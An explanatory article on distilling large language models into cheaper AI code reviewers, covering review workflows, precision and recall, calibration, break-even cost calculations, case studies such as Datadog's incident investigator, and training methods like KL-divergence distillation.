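# Distilling large language models into cheaper AI reviewers: savings, methods and losses

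## What is a distilled AI reviewer?

An AI reviewer is a language model that reports faults in a piece of work, most often a change to computer code. A distilled AI reviewer is a smaller model that learned to do this by imitating a larger one. Companies want smaller reviewers because the work is repetitive and there is a lot of it. Cursor, which makes a code editor, runs its reviewer Bugbot on more than two million code changes a month. According to *Code Review*, Anthropic's guide to its own review service, a review costs $15 to $25 on average and takes about 20 minutes.

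### One code change from start to finish

Programmers propose changes as diffs, which list the lines that a change removes and adds. *Custom Code Review rules for Codex* (Srikanth, 2026) describes a diff that changes one line in the repository of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The diff renames a notification that the program sends from `rawResponseItem/completed` to `rawResponseItem/done`. The new code compiles, but another product, Codex Cloud, listens for the old name and would stop receiving the notification.

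The setup in OpenAI's *Build Code Review with the Codex SDK* gives the model a page of instructions, the repository's name, a list of changed files and the diff, with five unchanged lines around each edit. The instructions tell the model to report only problems that the change introduces and that its author can act on. The model can also read the rest of the repository, which matters here because nothing in the one-line diff mentions Codex Cloud. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) compared a model that saw only the diff with one that could search the repository and run code, and found that the second caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms.

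The reviewer produces a list of findings in a fixed format. Each finding has a short title, an explanation, a file and line range, a priority from 0 to 3 and a confidence between 0 and 1. The reviewer then gives a verdict on the whole change, "patch is correct" or "patch is incorrect", with a separate confidence score. Srikanth's sample finding for the renamed notification is a request to keep the old name or add a backward-compatible event, and it cites a rule the team had written into the repository. Microsoft's *Code Review Full Output Format* has much the same fields, with severity given in words from critical to low.

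A script then posts each finding as a comment beside the relevant line, and the developer who wrote the change decides what to do. Anthropic's reviewer labels findings Important (fix before merging), Nit (minor) or Pre-existing (a bug that was already there), and it neither approves nor blocks changes. If it finds nothing, the change gets a note saying that no issues were found. Trębacz and colleagues report that developers at OpenAI alter their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. The other comments may have been wrong, or right but not worth the trouble.

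Models do many other tasks in which they compare an item with criteria and return a grade or a list of faults. An LLM judge grades the answers of other language models. CriticGPT, an early related system that OpenAI built in 2024, wrote critiques of ChatGPT's code. On naturally occurring bugs, human trainers preferred its critiques to ChatGPT's own in 63% of cases. Models also triage alerts for security teams and screen posts for online platforms.

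### Teacher, student and distillation

In distillation, a large model (the teacher) produces a target for each input, and training moves the output of a small model (the student) closer to that target. The target may be a set of probabilities. *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a picture that a teacher scores as 0.72 cat, 0.20 fox, 0.06 dog and 0.02 rabbit. The label "cat" alone would leave out that the animal looks somewhat like a fox. Similarly, a 0.55 probability that a code change is faulty shows that the case was close, which the label "faulty" would not. The target may also be text, such as a written review.

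Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) named the method in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* and credited earlier compression work by Rich Caruana and collaborators. On handwritten digits, their large network made 67 test errors, and a smaller one trained in the ordinary way made 146. When the smaller network also learned to match the large one's probabilities, it made 74.

Sentinel, a recent example from code review, is a model that checks other reviewers' comments. In *CRJudgeBench*, Pan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained it from an open model with 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as the teacher. Given a comment such as "Unused import", Sentinel searches the repository and judges whether the claim is true. During training, the teacher reviewed Sentinel's search and supplied a better next step. In one case, Sentinel had failed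 to find the import and was about to judge the comment false. The teacher's next step was to open the diff, which showed that the import had been added there.

Not every small reviewer comes about this way. A model can learn from people instead. In *Fine-Tuning Multilingual Language Models for Code Review* (2025) the researchers trained two models, of seven and eight billion parameters, to reproduce review comments that human developers had written. The mechanics are close to those of distillation from text, but the examples carry the habits of those developers and not those of a frontier model. (One of the two, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, had itself come out of a distillation, though of general reasoning, not of reviewing.)

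Reinforcement learning needs no example reviews. The model makes an attempt, a program scores it, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. *Introducing SWE-Check* (Feng, Ling and colleagues, 2026) describes a bug finder trained this way for the software company Cognition. The model examined past code changes, and its score depended on whether its reports matched bugs that developers had later traced to those changes. SWE-check is a specialised reviewer, a small model trained for one review task, but it is not distilled because it had no teacher.

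Compressing a model's weights is different again, because it shrinks a finished model. Pruning deletes weights that contribute little. Quantization stores weights with fewer digits, so a quantized reviewer is the same reviewer with some rounding error. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) notes that engineers can combine these steps with distillation. *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026) describes a Polish language model made by pruning a larger model and then using distillation to repair the damage.

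### Counting hits and misses

Suppose 1,000 code changes arrive, 50 of them contain a fault, and a reviewer flags 60.

| | Faulty change | Sound change | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer flags it | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Reviewer passes it | 20 | 920 | 940 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of reported faults that are real, here 30 of 60, or 0.50. Recall is the share of real faults that the reviewer reports, here 30 of 50, or 0.60. Raising one tends to lower the other, because a reviewer that comments on everything suspicious catches more faults but is wrong more often. *OpenCodeReview* (2026) compared several reviewers on both measures. Anthropic's Claude Code, tested with two underlying models, found 23% to 29% of the known issues at a precision of 7% to 8%. OpenAI's Codex found 5% at a precision of 28%.

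F1 folds precision (P) and recall (R) into one number, 2PR / (P + R), which stays low if either of them is low. For the reviewer in the table it is 0.55. The weighted version, F-beta, lets the user say which of the two matters more. Applied Compute's *Unlocking Real-Time Bug Detection at Cognition* (2026), an account of SWE-check by the firm that helped to train it, writes it out:

F-beta = (1 + β²) × P × R / (β² × P + R)

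With β = 1 this is F1. A β below 1 favours precision and a β above 1 favours recall. The choice can reverse a ranking. A more cautious reviewer that flags only 25 of the 1,000 changes, 20 of them rightly, has a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 0.40. It scores slightly below the reviewer in the table on F1 (0.53 against 0.55) but well above it with β = 0.5 (0.67 against 0.52). Feng's team trained early versions of SWE-check with β = 1. These versions flagged many harmless changes when colleagues tried them out, and the team moved to β = 0.5.

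Whether a missed problem or a false alarm is worse depends on what the reviewer is allowed to do. Trębacz and colleagues accept lower recall in return for precision, arguing that people stop using a noisy tool. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Code Review*, Cihan, İçöz and colleagues (2025) consider missed problems worse when the model approves code, because a wrong approval lets a bug into the product, while a wrong rejection mostly inconveniences the author. These positions are compatible because when a reviewer only comments, a person can still catch what it misses, which may not be true when it approves code.

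Published figures are also based on different definitions of a hit. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) matches a finding to a known error by line number (within five lines), shared keywords and type of error. OpenHands' *The Verification Stack* (2026) defines precision as the share of the bot's suggestions that ended up in the merged code, which measures whether people took the advice. Precision scores under the two definitions are therefore hard to compare, even when they are equal.

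### Why accuracy and agreement mislead

Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, doesn't distinguish the reviewer in the table from a program that approves every change without reading it. Both are right 950 times in 1,000.

Agreement with the teacher has the same weakness. If the teacher flags 5% of changes, a student that approves everything agrees with it 95% of the time. Measuring agreement separately on the changes that the teacher flagged reveals the failure, because this student scores zero on them. Flag rates can be much higher in practice. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) reports findings on 31% of the company's own changes of under 50 lines, and the same student would agree with such a teacher only 69% of the time. But the faults that people most want to catch are a fraction of those findings, so if only those faults counted as flags, a student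 that approves everything would again show high overall agreement.

Faults are common in Pan and colleagues' benchmark. Of its 359 review comments, 63.8% make a correct technical claim, so a judge that accepts every comment scores 63.8%. Claude Opus 5 scored 67.1% and caught only 11.5% of the bad comments. Sentinel scored 76.6% and caught 37.7%, a much larger difference than the accuracy figures suggest. The researchers made most of the bad comments themselves by negating a sentence, swapping a name or attaching a comment to the wrong piece of code, because only 65 of the 829 genuine comments they kept were wrong. At that rate, accepting every comment would score 92%.

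### Score, confidence and judgement

A reviewer is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If it marks a hundred findings with a confidence of 0.8, about eighty of them should be real faults.

A student could match its teacher's F1 and still report meaningless confidences. In *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*, Wang (2026) uses the term "retention assumption" for the belief that a student with the teacher's score must also have the abilities that made the score trustworthy. This does not follow, because two models with equal scores may fail on different inputs, assign different probabilities and abstain on different inputs. Only measurement can show how much of the teacher's score, confidence and judgement a given student has lost, and each must be measured separately.

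Judgement is the hardest of these to define, and the term is of little use unless someone can test for it. It can reasonably refer to four abilities.

A reviewer with judgement can apply criteria it was not trained on. Srikanth describes a test of this ability in OpenAI's full-size reviewer. The testers wrote rules into repositories, like the one that protects the notification name, and planted violations. With the rules available, the reviewer reported 98% of the required findings, against 58.3% in the baseline. A student that had learned only what its teacher usually flags might gain much less from a new rule.

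It also ignores changes that don't affect how the program behaves. Its findings should stay the same if someone renames a variable throughout a file or reflows the comments.

The reviewer ranks problems by severity, which depends on the setting. A one-line edit that would have broken authentication for a production service, a case Anthropic reports from its own use, should rank at the top. A typo in a comment may deserve a mention in a public code library, but Trębacz and colleagues suggest it may not be worth raising in a personal research notebook. Testers can compare the reviewer's ranking with experienced developers' or the teacher model's.

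Finally, it stays silent or defers when that is the better course. Test sets can include sound changes, for which the right output is nothing. Feng and colleagues scored SWE-check in this way: an empty report on a clean change earned full marks and any finding earned zero. For doubtful cases Trębacz and colleagues give a formula for the value of a comment:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

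If a real catch saves an hour, checking any comment takes ten minutes, and a false alarm wastes another twenty, a comment breaks even when it has a 37.5% chance of being right. Below that, the reviewer should post nothing or, if the possible fault is grave, escalate the case to the teacher or a person. This rule works only if the reviewer's confidence matches how often it is right. A student whose confidence runs 20 percentage points too high would post comments with as low as a 17.5% chance of being right, and each comment at that level would lose the developer 16 minutes on average.

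## When does replacing the large reviewer save money?

A student is cheaper to run than its teacher, but a company first has to pay to build it, and that includes paying for the teacher's reviews in the training set. If the teacher costs $0.20 a review, 10,000 examples cost $2,000. At the $15 to $25 a review that Anthropic quotes for its own service, they would cost $150,000 to $250,000.

The number of training examples varies widely. LangChain's *Building a 100x Cheaper Trace Judge with Fireworks* (2026) describes a small LLM judge, trained on about 700 conversations, that looks for conversations in which the user thinks an AI assistant has made a mistake. A panel of models labelled each conversation, a second panel settled disagreements, and people labelled whatever was still in dispute. Gibson and Elmalaha, in *Frontier quality at 1% of the cost*, used hundreds of thousands of examples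 for a specialised classifier, not necessarily a distilled one, that screens content on Airbnb for breaches of its pricing policy. Engineers also have to clean the examples, train the student and test it on confirmed faults. With only a few hundred examples, their wages probably exceed the computing bill.

A company that hosts the student itself also has to keep paying for the graphics processor (GPU) after launch, whether or not any reviews come in. At October 2026 prices, Gibson and Elmalaha found that Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were cheaper than a dedicated GPU below roughly 15 to 30 requests a minute. At thousands of requests a minute, frontier models cost about a hundred times as much as the GPU. The prompts were only about 400 words long. Code reviews cost more each because they involve more text, so a GPU would probably pay for itself at a lower volume.

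The student also needs retraining when the code changes or a better teacher appears. ZenML's *Fine-Tuning Qwen3-32B for Automated Workflow Generation from Natural Language* (2026) reports that Shopify replaced a frontier model with a tuned open model that writes automated workflows for merchants. The new model was 68% cheaper, but at launch there was a 35% gap in how often merchants activated its workflows. Shopify closed the gap by retraining every week on new data. A reviewer trained on last year's code may need similar upkeep, though Shopify's model does a different task.

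### The break-even volume

Let F be the fixed cost of building the student, cT the teacher's cost per review and cS the student's. For N reviews the teacher costs N × cT and the student costs F + N × cS. These are equal when

N = F / (cT − cS)

Suppose F is $36,000, the teacher costs $0.20 a review and the student costs $0.02. Each review saves $0.18, so the student pays for itself after 200,000 reviews. Cursor, with more than two million changes a month, would reach that number in about three days. A company with 2,000 changes a month would need more than eight years.

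Replacing the large reviewer can save money even at low volume if each review is expensive. If the teacher costs $20 a review, which is about what Anthropic charges, and the student costs $2, the savings cover the same $36,000 after 2,000 reviews.

The student's cost per review depends on volume, because an idle GPU costs as much as a busy one. At an assumed $2 an hour, a GPU costs $1,440 in a 30-day month. Over 72,000 reviews that comes to $0.02 each, as in the example. Over 7,200 it comes to $0.20, and the student saves nothing. Paying a hosting company by the token avoids this problem. Escalation also raises the cost. If the student passes a fifth of its cases to the teacher, the average review costs $0.06. Retraining adds a further cost. If it costs $6,000 a month, the savings from about 33,000 reviews a month are needed to cover it, even without escalation.

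### Adding the cost of errors

So far we have assumed that the two reviewers are equally good. Suppose instead that 5% of changes are faulty and that the student's recall is 10 percentage points below the teacher's. The student then misses an extra 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005 faults per review, or one extra fault in every 200 reviews. Over those 200 reviews it saves $36. If a missed fault costs more than $36 on average, the company loses money however many reviews it runs.

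At $90 an hour, $36 pays for only 24 minutes of a developer's time, and many bugs take longer than that to trace and repair after release. But the $36 is an average over all the faults that the teacher would have caught and the student misses. Tests or human reviewers will catch some of these anyway, and others will never cause a problem. A few may be as serious as the authentication bug that Anthropic describes, and one of those can outweigh thousands of trivial misses. So it matters a lot which faults the student misses, and an overall recall figure doesn't show that.

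False alarms work the same way. At $90 an hour, the half-hour false alarm from the previous section costs $45, and one extra false alarm in every 250 reviews cancels the saving. With both kinds of error included:

net saving per review = (cT − cS) − (p × r × M) − (a × K)

Here p is the share of changes that are faulty, r is the drop in recall, M is the cost of a missed fault, a is the number of extra false alarms per review and K is the cost of each false alarm. The new break-even volume is F divided by the net saving. If a missed fault costs $18 and false alarms stay the same, the net saving is $0.09 and the break-even volume doubles to 400,000. If the student raises fewer false alarms than the teacher, a is negative and the saving grows.

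In the example, the saving in computing is worth about seven seconds of a developer's time, so small differences in quality matter more than the price of the model, at least when the teacher costs only $0.20. With the $20 teacher and the $2 student, the student is worth using despite the same loss of recall, as long as a missed fault costs less than $3,600.

Speed can also matter more than price. Airbnb's classifier must return a score within 200 milliseconds because it decides whether content can go online. The tuned model typically took 35 milliseconds and the frontier models about 900, so the frontier models would have been too slow even if they were free.

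### Datadog's alert investigator

Datadog sells software that monitors other companies' systems and raises alerts when something goes wrong. Engineers who receive an alert usually want to know which recent change caused the problem. This is the reverse of code review, which starts with a change and looks for faults in it.

In September 2026, Scott Kramer and Junaid Ahmed of Datadog described a distilled model for finding the change that caused an incident. Park (2026), in *Datadog가 공개한 장애 원인 변경을 찾는 에이전트 학습기 활용기*, a Korean account of their work, explains why they wanted one. Datadog already had a rules-based tool that ranks recent changes within seconds and costs so little that some customers get it free, but it is less accurate on complicated incidents. Its AI agent, Bits Investigation, reads logs and weighs evidence over many steps, but running it with frontier models on every alert would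 cost too much. Customers interact with millions of separate monitors each week, so even a few cents per investigation adds up.

The team first tried better prompts for a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, but the model kept searching too widely until it ran out of steps or context. The team then had a larger model, GLM-5.3, investigate incidents, and kept the investigations whose conclusions matched those of Bits Investigation. It trained Qwen on the full record of each one, including the searches. The training set grew from 100 examples to 186. At $0.06 per investigation, the 186 examples cost about $11, not counting the investigations the team discarded.

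According to Plushcap's *September 2026 Summaries* (2026), which condenses posts from Datadog's blog, the evaluation used 326 later incidents and measured Recall@5, the share of the relevant changes that appear among a model's top five suggestions. On Datadog's internal incidents, the student scored 0.55, which is 87% of the teacher's 0.63. The estimated cost per investigation fell from $0.06 to $0.003. The student also beat both the untrained Qwen model and a rules-based ranker.

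If each incident has one relevant change, the 13% loss means that the student lists that change in 55 cases out of 100, compared with 63 for the teacher. The engineer therefore reads five wrong suggestions in 45 cases instead of 37, an increase of about a fifth. The student may also solve some incidents that the teacher didn't, in which case it fails on more than eight that the teacher solved.

Over 100 investigations, the student saves $5.70 but adds eight misses. By the error-adjusted formula, it saves money only if a miss costs less than about $0.71, which pays for less than half a minute of an engineer's time at $90 an hour. When a person is waiting for the answer, the teacher is almost certainly cheaper once misses are counted.

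But Datadog built the student mainly for alerts that nobody would pay a frontier model to investigate, which are most of them. The realistic alternative there is the rules-based tool, so the student only has to find enough extra causes to justify $0.003 per investigation. Similarly, a team that can afford the teacher on only a tenth of its code changes might use a student on the rest. Any real fault the student catches there is a gain, provided that its false alarms don't cost more than those catches save.

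These scores measure agreement with Bits Investigation, because Datadog had no independent record of what caused each incident. Some of the student's and teacher's answers that were counted as misses may therefore have been correct.

Edge Delta, another monitoring company, had less success with a small model. Its *Can a model you host yourself diagnose incidents like a frontier one?* compares a tuned model of 32 billion parameters with GPT-5.5 on 50 incidents. The tuned model passed 44% and GPT-5.5 passed 72%. Under more lenient grading, the figures were 80% and 100%. Before training, the small model had passed only 8%, or 50% under the lenient grading, so training helped a lot, but it left a much wider gap than Datadog's. The tasks and teachers differ, so the 87% that Datadog's student retained is a poor guide to what another team should expect.

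### Cheaper ways to use untrained models

Distillation saves money only if it costs less than the cheapest adequate alternative, which may not be the teacher at full price. One alternative is a small model with better instructions. *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* (2026) describes an agent that rewrites the instructions and tools around a small model. On many routine business tasks, small models then matched large ones at 90% lower cost. *Matching a Frontier Model at 7% of the Inference Cost* (Nambiar, 2026) adapted instructions to each model on a banking benchmark and, in one configuration, sent difficult situations to a larger model. The costs leave out developers' time, and the method needs some way to tell successful runs from failed ones, so a team that avoids training a student may still have to collect much of the same evidence.

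Datadog improved another agent, one that suggests faster database queries, mostly by experimenting with its design. According to daily.dev's summary, an automated tool ran 23 experiments overnight, moved the agent from Claude Sonnet to the smaller Haiku and added a second pass to verify its findings. Precision rose from 0.54 to 0.86. Datadog built 100 test cases for this agent, 30 of which needed no change. That is a small set for comparing so many versions, and precision doesn't measure how many real problems the agent missed.

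Better instructions are not always enough. They failed in Datadog's alert project, and at Airbnb the models that were fast enough performed well below the tuned one even with a detailed 2,700-word prompt. LangChain's untrained Qwen model scored 83.2% on conversations from a second product, but a judge that never reported an error would have scored about 82%, because only about 18% of the conversations contained a perceived error. Training on that product's conversations raised the score to 91.3%, against 90.2% for Claude Opus, a difference of two conversations out of 184. Still, a prompt takes much less work to test than a student model, so it makes sense to try one first.

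Another option is to ask a small model several times and average its scores. Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, tested this with LLMs that judge text rather than review code. Each of 1,753 questions came with four answers, one of them correct. The judge scored every answer from 1 to 10 and passed only if the correct one scored higher than all the others. GPT-5.4 nano, whose tokens cost about a twelfth as much as those of the full GPT-5.4, passed about 52% of the time when it scored each answer once. Averaging eight scores per answer raised this to 71.4%, almost the same as the full model scoring once (71.7%), at 0.4 times the cost. Most of the gain came with the first three scores.

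This result slightly overstates the benefit of voting. With a single vote, the full model tied for the top score on 20.4% of the questions, and every tie counted as a failure. Averaging breaks ties, so part of the improvement comes from the scoring rule. A code reviewer that only decides whether to report a fault might gain less. Nano also made the same choice as the eight-vote full model only about 70% of the time, so the two often failed on different questions. Averaging reduces random variation in a model's answers, but it can't correct a mistake that the model makes every time.

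Eight votes were cheap because the provider charged for the input once and only the output grew. The same would be true of a reviewer that sees just the diff, but not of one that searches the repository, because each run would read its own set of files. Mane (2026), in *How to cut the cost of running AI agents*, cites data in which input accounts for about 85% of a typical agent session's cost, so eight separate searches could cost nearly eight times as much as one.

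Lail and Markham got better results from eight votes of GPT-5.4 mini, a mid-sized model, than from one vote of the full model. The eight votes scored 79.2% at 1.2 times the cost. Adding one sentence about what to look for raised the score to 81.5%.

A company can also keep the teacher and pay less for it. Many providers give a discount for batch processing, which returns results later. Fronset's *Batch Saves Money, but a Cheaper Model at Equal Quality Saves More* found discounts of 16% to 77%, mostly near half, with no change in quality. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, extracted data from text for $0.07 a task in batch and $0.13 otherwise. Batch processing suits a nightly scan of a repository better than a review that a developer needs before merging a change.

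Caching gives a discount on input that repeats the beginning of an earlier request, such as the page of instructions that precedes every diff. Suppose input makes up 85% of the bill, 71% of that input is cached, and cached text costs a tenth of the normal price. Caching would then cut the bill by 54%. Gibson and Elmalaha used the 71% figure in their estimates but got a lower rate in practice. Reviews with long diffs and short instructions would also save less.

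Finally, a program can choose a model for each step. Khalil's *Subtask-Specific Routing* reports that an experimental router matched Claude Opus 5 on a set of coding tasks for 46% less, because agents spend most of their steps reading files and running tests. Agarwal, Namyar and colleagues (2026) built Switchcraft, which picks the cheapest model likely to use a software tool correctly. gentic.news reports that Switchcraft cut costs by 84% and was at least as accurate as the best single model. It also reports that models with lower prices per token sometimes cost more overall because they used more tokens to reason. Measuring the cost of a whole review is therefore more reliable than comparing price lists.

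The table compares the $36,000 student with some of these options. It is illustrative and assumes that every option reviews equally well.

| Alternative to the student | Cost per review | Student saves | Break-even volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher at full price | $0.20 | $0.18 | 200,000 |
| Teacher in batch, at half price | $0.10 | $0.08 | 450,000 |
| Eight votes of a small model, at 0.4 times the price | $0.08 | $0.06 | 600,000 |
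| Small model with adapted instructions, 90% cheaper | $0.02 | $0 | Never |

### How long the saving lasts

The alternatives also get better while the student is in use. Suppose a company runs 20,000 reviews a month and expects to recover its $36,000 in ten months. After five months, a new model appears that matches the teacher for $0.05 a review. The company has recovered $18,000 by then, but the student now saves only $0.03 a review compared with the new model, so recovering the other $18,000 will take another 30 months.

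The company should keep the student if it is as good as the new model, since the money spent building it is gone either way. But if the student's recall is 10 points lower, it is worth keeping only while a missed fault costs less than $6.

Small models have improved quickly enough to make this a real risk. On Edge Delta's *RCA Bench*, which tests how well models diagnose incidents, the older open model Qwen3-32B scored 0.356. The newer and slightly smaller Qwen3.8-27B scored 0.944 without special training, close to the 0.963 of GLM-5.3, the teacher model Datadog used. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash equalled GLM-5.3. This benchmark doesn't test Datadog's task, and many models score close to the maximum. But a team that had spent months tuning the older Qwen model might now get better results by downloading its successor. Some untuned small models already beat larger ones at code review.

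In Fronset's *When LLM Score Bands Overlap, Buy the Cheapest Model in the Group*, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 tied at scoring short posts for relevance, but a run cost $0.07 with Haiku and $0.54 with Opus. A company that distilled Opus for that job and compared the student's cost only with Opus's would overstate its saving, because Haiku already did the job equally well for about an eighth of the price.

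But newer models are not always cheaper. Fronset found that a preview of Tencent's Hy4 tied with the older Hy3 on three tasks but cost about ten times as much or more. A company can't know how long its student will keep its advantage, so a student that pays for itself in three months is a much safer investment than one that needs two years. The company can make the next student cheaper by keeping the work that doesn't depend on the model, especially the confirmed faults and the test set. If the provider's terms allow it, the company can also train a newer small model on the teacher's old reviews.

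## How is a large model's reviewing taught to a small one?

Engineers distill a reviewer in a loop. They collect code changes, have the large model (the teacher) review them, and discard the reviews that look wrong. They train the small model (the student) on the rest, test it, and then gather more examples of whatever it got wrong. Most of the mathematics concerns the training step, but bad examples can make the student a poor reviewer whatever formula the engineers choose.

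### Collecting changes and reviews

A company's own version history is the obvious first source of training data, because it holds old diffs together with people's comments and the fixes that followed. Public data can supplement it. *Distilling a 1.5B Code Reviewer That Rivals LLMs* (Pillai, 2026), a talk by a Red Hat engineer, describes combining 200 real reviews from one open-source project with about 8,000 public examples in Go, Python and YAML. A 7-billion-parameter teacher model generated structured reviews from this material to train a 1.5-billion-parameter student.

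The collection needs sound changes as well as faulty ones, or the student will learn to comment on every change. But if only 5% of changes are faulty, a random sample of 10,000 will contain only about 500 faulty ones. Engineers can add more faulty changes, but the student may then overestimate how common faults are in actual use.

The strongest available teacher is not always the best choice. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) reports experiments in which the student's size and amount of training were fixed. Better teachers produced better students up to a point, beyond which they produced worse ones. More training changed which teacher was best. These experiments concerned general language modelling, so a team can't use them to pick a teacher for code review, but they are a reason to try two teachers before paying for 10,000 reviews from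 the more expensive one.

A company with very little history can have the teacher invent the examples. Golebiowski, Gryka and colleagues, in *Machine Learning Without Data*, describe a platform from their company, Distil Labs, that starts with a description of the task and 10 to 50 examples and generates about 10,000 more. A plain request for "more like these" tends to produce repetitive results. The platform therefore draws a set of properties first, such as length, topic and difficulty, and then asks the teacher for an example that has them. It draws the properties θ from

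p(θ | D) ∝ p(D | θ) × p(θ)

Here p(θ) is a broad initial guess about which examples are plausible, and D is the handful of real examples, which shift that guess towards what the company sees. For a code reviewer, one draw might be a long, moderately difficult Python diff with a missing permission check.

Four automatic checks then decide which examples to keep. The platform drops an example if its length falls outside the 5th to 95th percentile of the real ones, or if it doesn't start with a letter or number. It also drops an example that is nearly a copy of an earlier one (a word-overlap score above 0.9) or resembles none of them (below 0.1). If the output has a fixed format, the platform checks the fields and their permitted values. A team would have to adapt these rules for code, since lines in a diff often start with a plus or minus sign.

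Students with three billion parameters matched or beat a 70-billion-parameter teacher on nine of ten datasets. The datasets covered tasks such as sorting customer queries and answering questions from documents, but none involved code review. Golebiowski and colleagues attribute the result partly to the checks, which they say filter out the teacher's mistakes. But all four checks concern form, so a wrong answer in the right format passes them. The explanation is more convincing for tasks where format errors are common. One of the largest gains, from 0.50 to 0.70, came on a task that required exact commands for ordering pizza.

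### Removing bad reviews

Engineers need evidence from outside the teacher to find out whether a review is true. The most direct way to get it is to run the code. If the teacher writes that a function crashes on an empty list, a program can call the function with an empty list and check whether it crashes. This works only for faults that show up when the code runs, and only in repositories that the engineers can build.

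The repository's later history covers more cases. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Distilling Desired Comments for Enhanced Code Review with Large Language Models*, keep a review comment only if it makes the developer's next fix easier to predict. They measure this with perplexity, which is low when a language model assigns a text a high probability. For a text of N tokens (words or pieces of words),

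PPL = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log P(token | the tokens before it))

They calculate the perplexity of the fix twice, once from the original code alone and once from the code plus the comment. The comment's score is the difference:

score = PPL(fix | code) − PPL(fix | code, comment)

If the perplexity is 3.0 without the comment and 2.2 with it, the score is 0.8 and the comment is kept. Comments that score zero or below are removed. For example, the comment "Return error instead" passed, and the developer did return the error. A comment that asked the developer to pass a value around in hertz failed, and the developer's next edit had nothing to do with units.

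Yu and colleagues took the median of four models' scores to make the scores steadier. The filter's decisions were right 86.67% of the time, compared with 76.50% for GPT-4o. It accepted fewer than half of the comments in CodeReviewer, a widely used dataset with more than 150,000 entries. A student model trained on the raw dataset would therefore learn from more poor comments than good ones.

Yu and colleagues filtered comments written by people, but the same score should work for a teacher's reviews of old changes, because the fixes already exist. However, a real fault that nobody fixed looks like a false alarm, so the student would learn to overlook whatever the company's developers overlook. An empty review also has no comment to score, so engineers need other evidence that the change was sound, such as a long period in which nobody had to repair those lines.

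When there are no tests or fixes to check the teacher's output against, a team can compare it with another model's output. Datadog, for example, kept only the investigations that agreed with its existing agent. This removes random mistakes made by only one model but keeps any mistake that both make.

### Imitating finished reviews

In the simplest form of training, the teacher's review serves as the correct answer, and the student learns to predict it one token at a time. Let x be the instructions and the diff, y the teacher's review and π the student's probabilities. The loss, which training tries to make small, is

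L = −Σ log π(y_t | x, y_<t)

where y_t is the token at position t and y_<t is everything before it. A token to which the student gives a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one at 0.05 adds 3.0, so training concentrates on the tokens that the student would not have written. This method needs only the teacher's text, which every provider supplies.

Training the small model is quick. Most teams use LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. Pillai reports a training run of two hours on one GPU, or 18 minutes on 20.

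A drawback is that the loss gives no extra weight to the tokens that matter. In a 60-token finding, one token may set the severity, while most of the others are phrasing the teacher uses in every review. A student can greatly reduce its loss by learning that phrasing. Song and Zheng cite earlier work in which small models picked up the style of a large model's answers without the ability behind them.

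Adding the teacher's written reasoning gives the student more to learn from. If r is the reasoning and y the review that follows it, the loss becomes

L = −log π(r | x) − log π(y | x, r)

Renaming a notification in OpenAI's Codex repository would have cut off Codex Cloud. A student model trained on only the diff and the final finding has no evidence connecting them, so it may learn to make up a product that depends on the old name. If the training text also includes the search for the old name and its result, the student can learn to search. Datadog trained its student on full investigations like this. Golebiowski and colleagues also cite a study in which a 770-million-parameter model trained on labels and explanations outperformed a 540-billion-parameter model.

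A student that writes out its reasoning before each review produces more tokens, which reduces the saving. The teacher's reasoning also needs its own filter, because a teacher can reach the right verdict for a wrong reason, and a check on the verdict alone will miss the error.

### Matching the teacher's probabilities

If the engineers can see the teacher's probabilities, they can train the student to match those instead of the finished text. The usual measure of the mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

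KL(q ‖ π) = Σ q(a) × log(q(a) / π(a))

Here q is the teacher's probability for each option a, and π is the student's. Suppose a reviewer only has to answer "faulty" or "sound", and the teacher assigns "faulty" a probability of 0.55. The divergence is 0.69 if the student assigns it 0.95, 0.02 if it assigns 0.65 and zero if it assigns 0.55. Training on the label "faulty" alone would reverse this order. The loss would be 0.05 at 0.95 and 0.60 at 0.55, so training would push the student's probability above the teacher's.

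In a written review, the same sum runs over the whole vocabulary at every token. Text alone can approximate the result. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, published in October 2025, points out that sampling text from the teacher leads to the same objective on average. If the teacher reviewed one change 100 times and called it faulty in 55 of them, those reviews would teach the student roughly the same thing as the probability of 0.55, but they would cost 100 times as much as one review.

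Temperature is an adjustment for teachers that are nearly certain. A model first computes a raw score z for each option and then turns the scores into probabilities:

p(a) = exp(z_a / T) / Σ exp(z_b / T)

The temperature T is normally 1, and raising it brings the probabilities closer together. If the teacher's raw scores are 4 for "faulty" and 0 for "sound", the result is:

| Temperature | Faulty | Sound |
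|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.27 |

During training, the engineers raise the temperature for both models so that the less likely options have more influence on the student, then set it back to 1 afterwards. A higher temperature only narrows the gap between the probabilities when there are two options, but it can reveal more when there are four levels of severity. A teacher may give "critical" a probability of 98% and still give "major" ten times the probability of "trivial", a difference that has little effect on the student at a temperature of 1.

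Where confirmed labels exist, engineers can combine them with the teacher's probabilities:

L = (1 − α) × (loss on the confirmed label) + α × T² × KL(q_T ‖ π_T)

The weight α sets how much the teacher influences the student. The factor T² offsets the effect of a higher temperature, which shrinks the teacher's corrections by about that amount. The confirmed labels partly protect the student from the teacher's errors.

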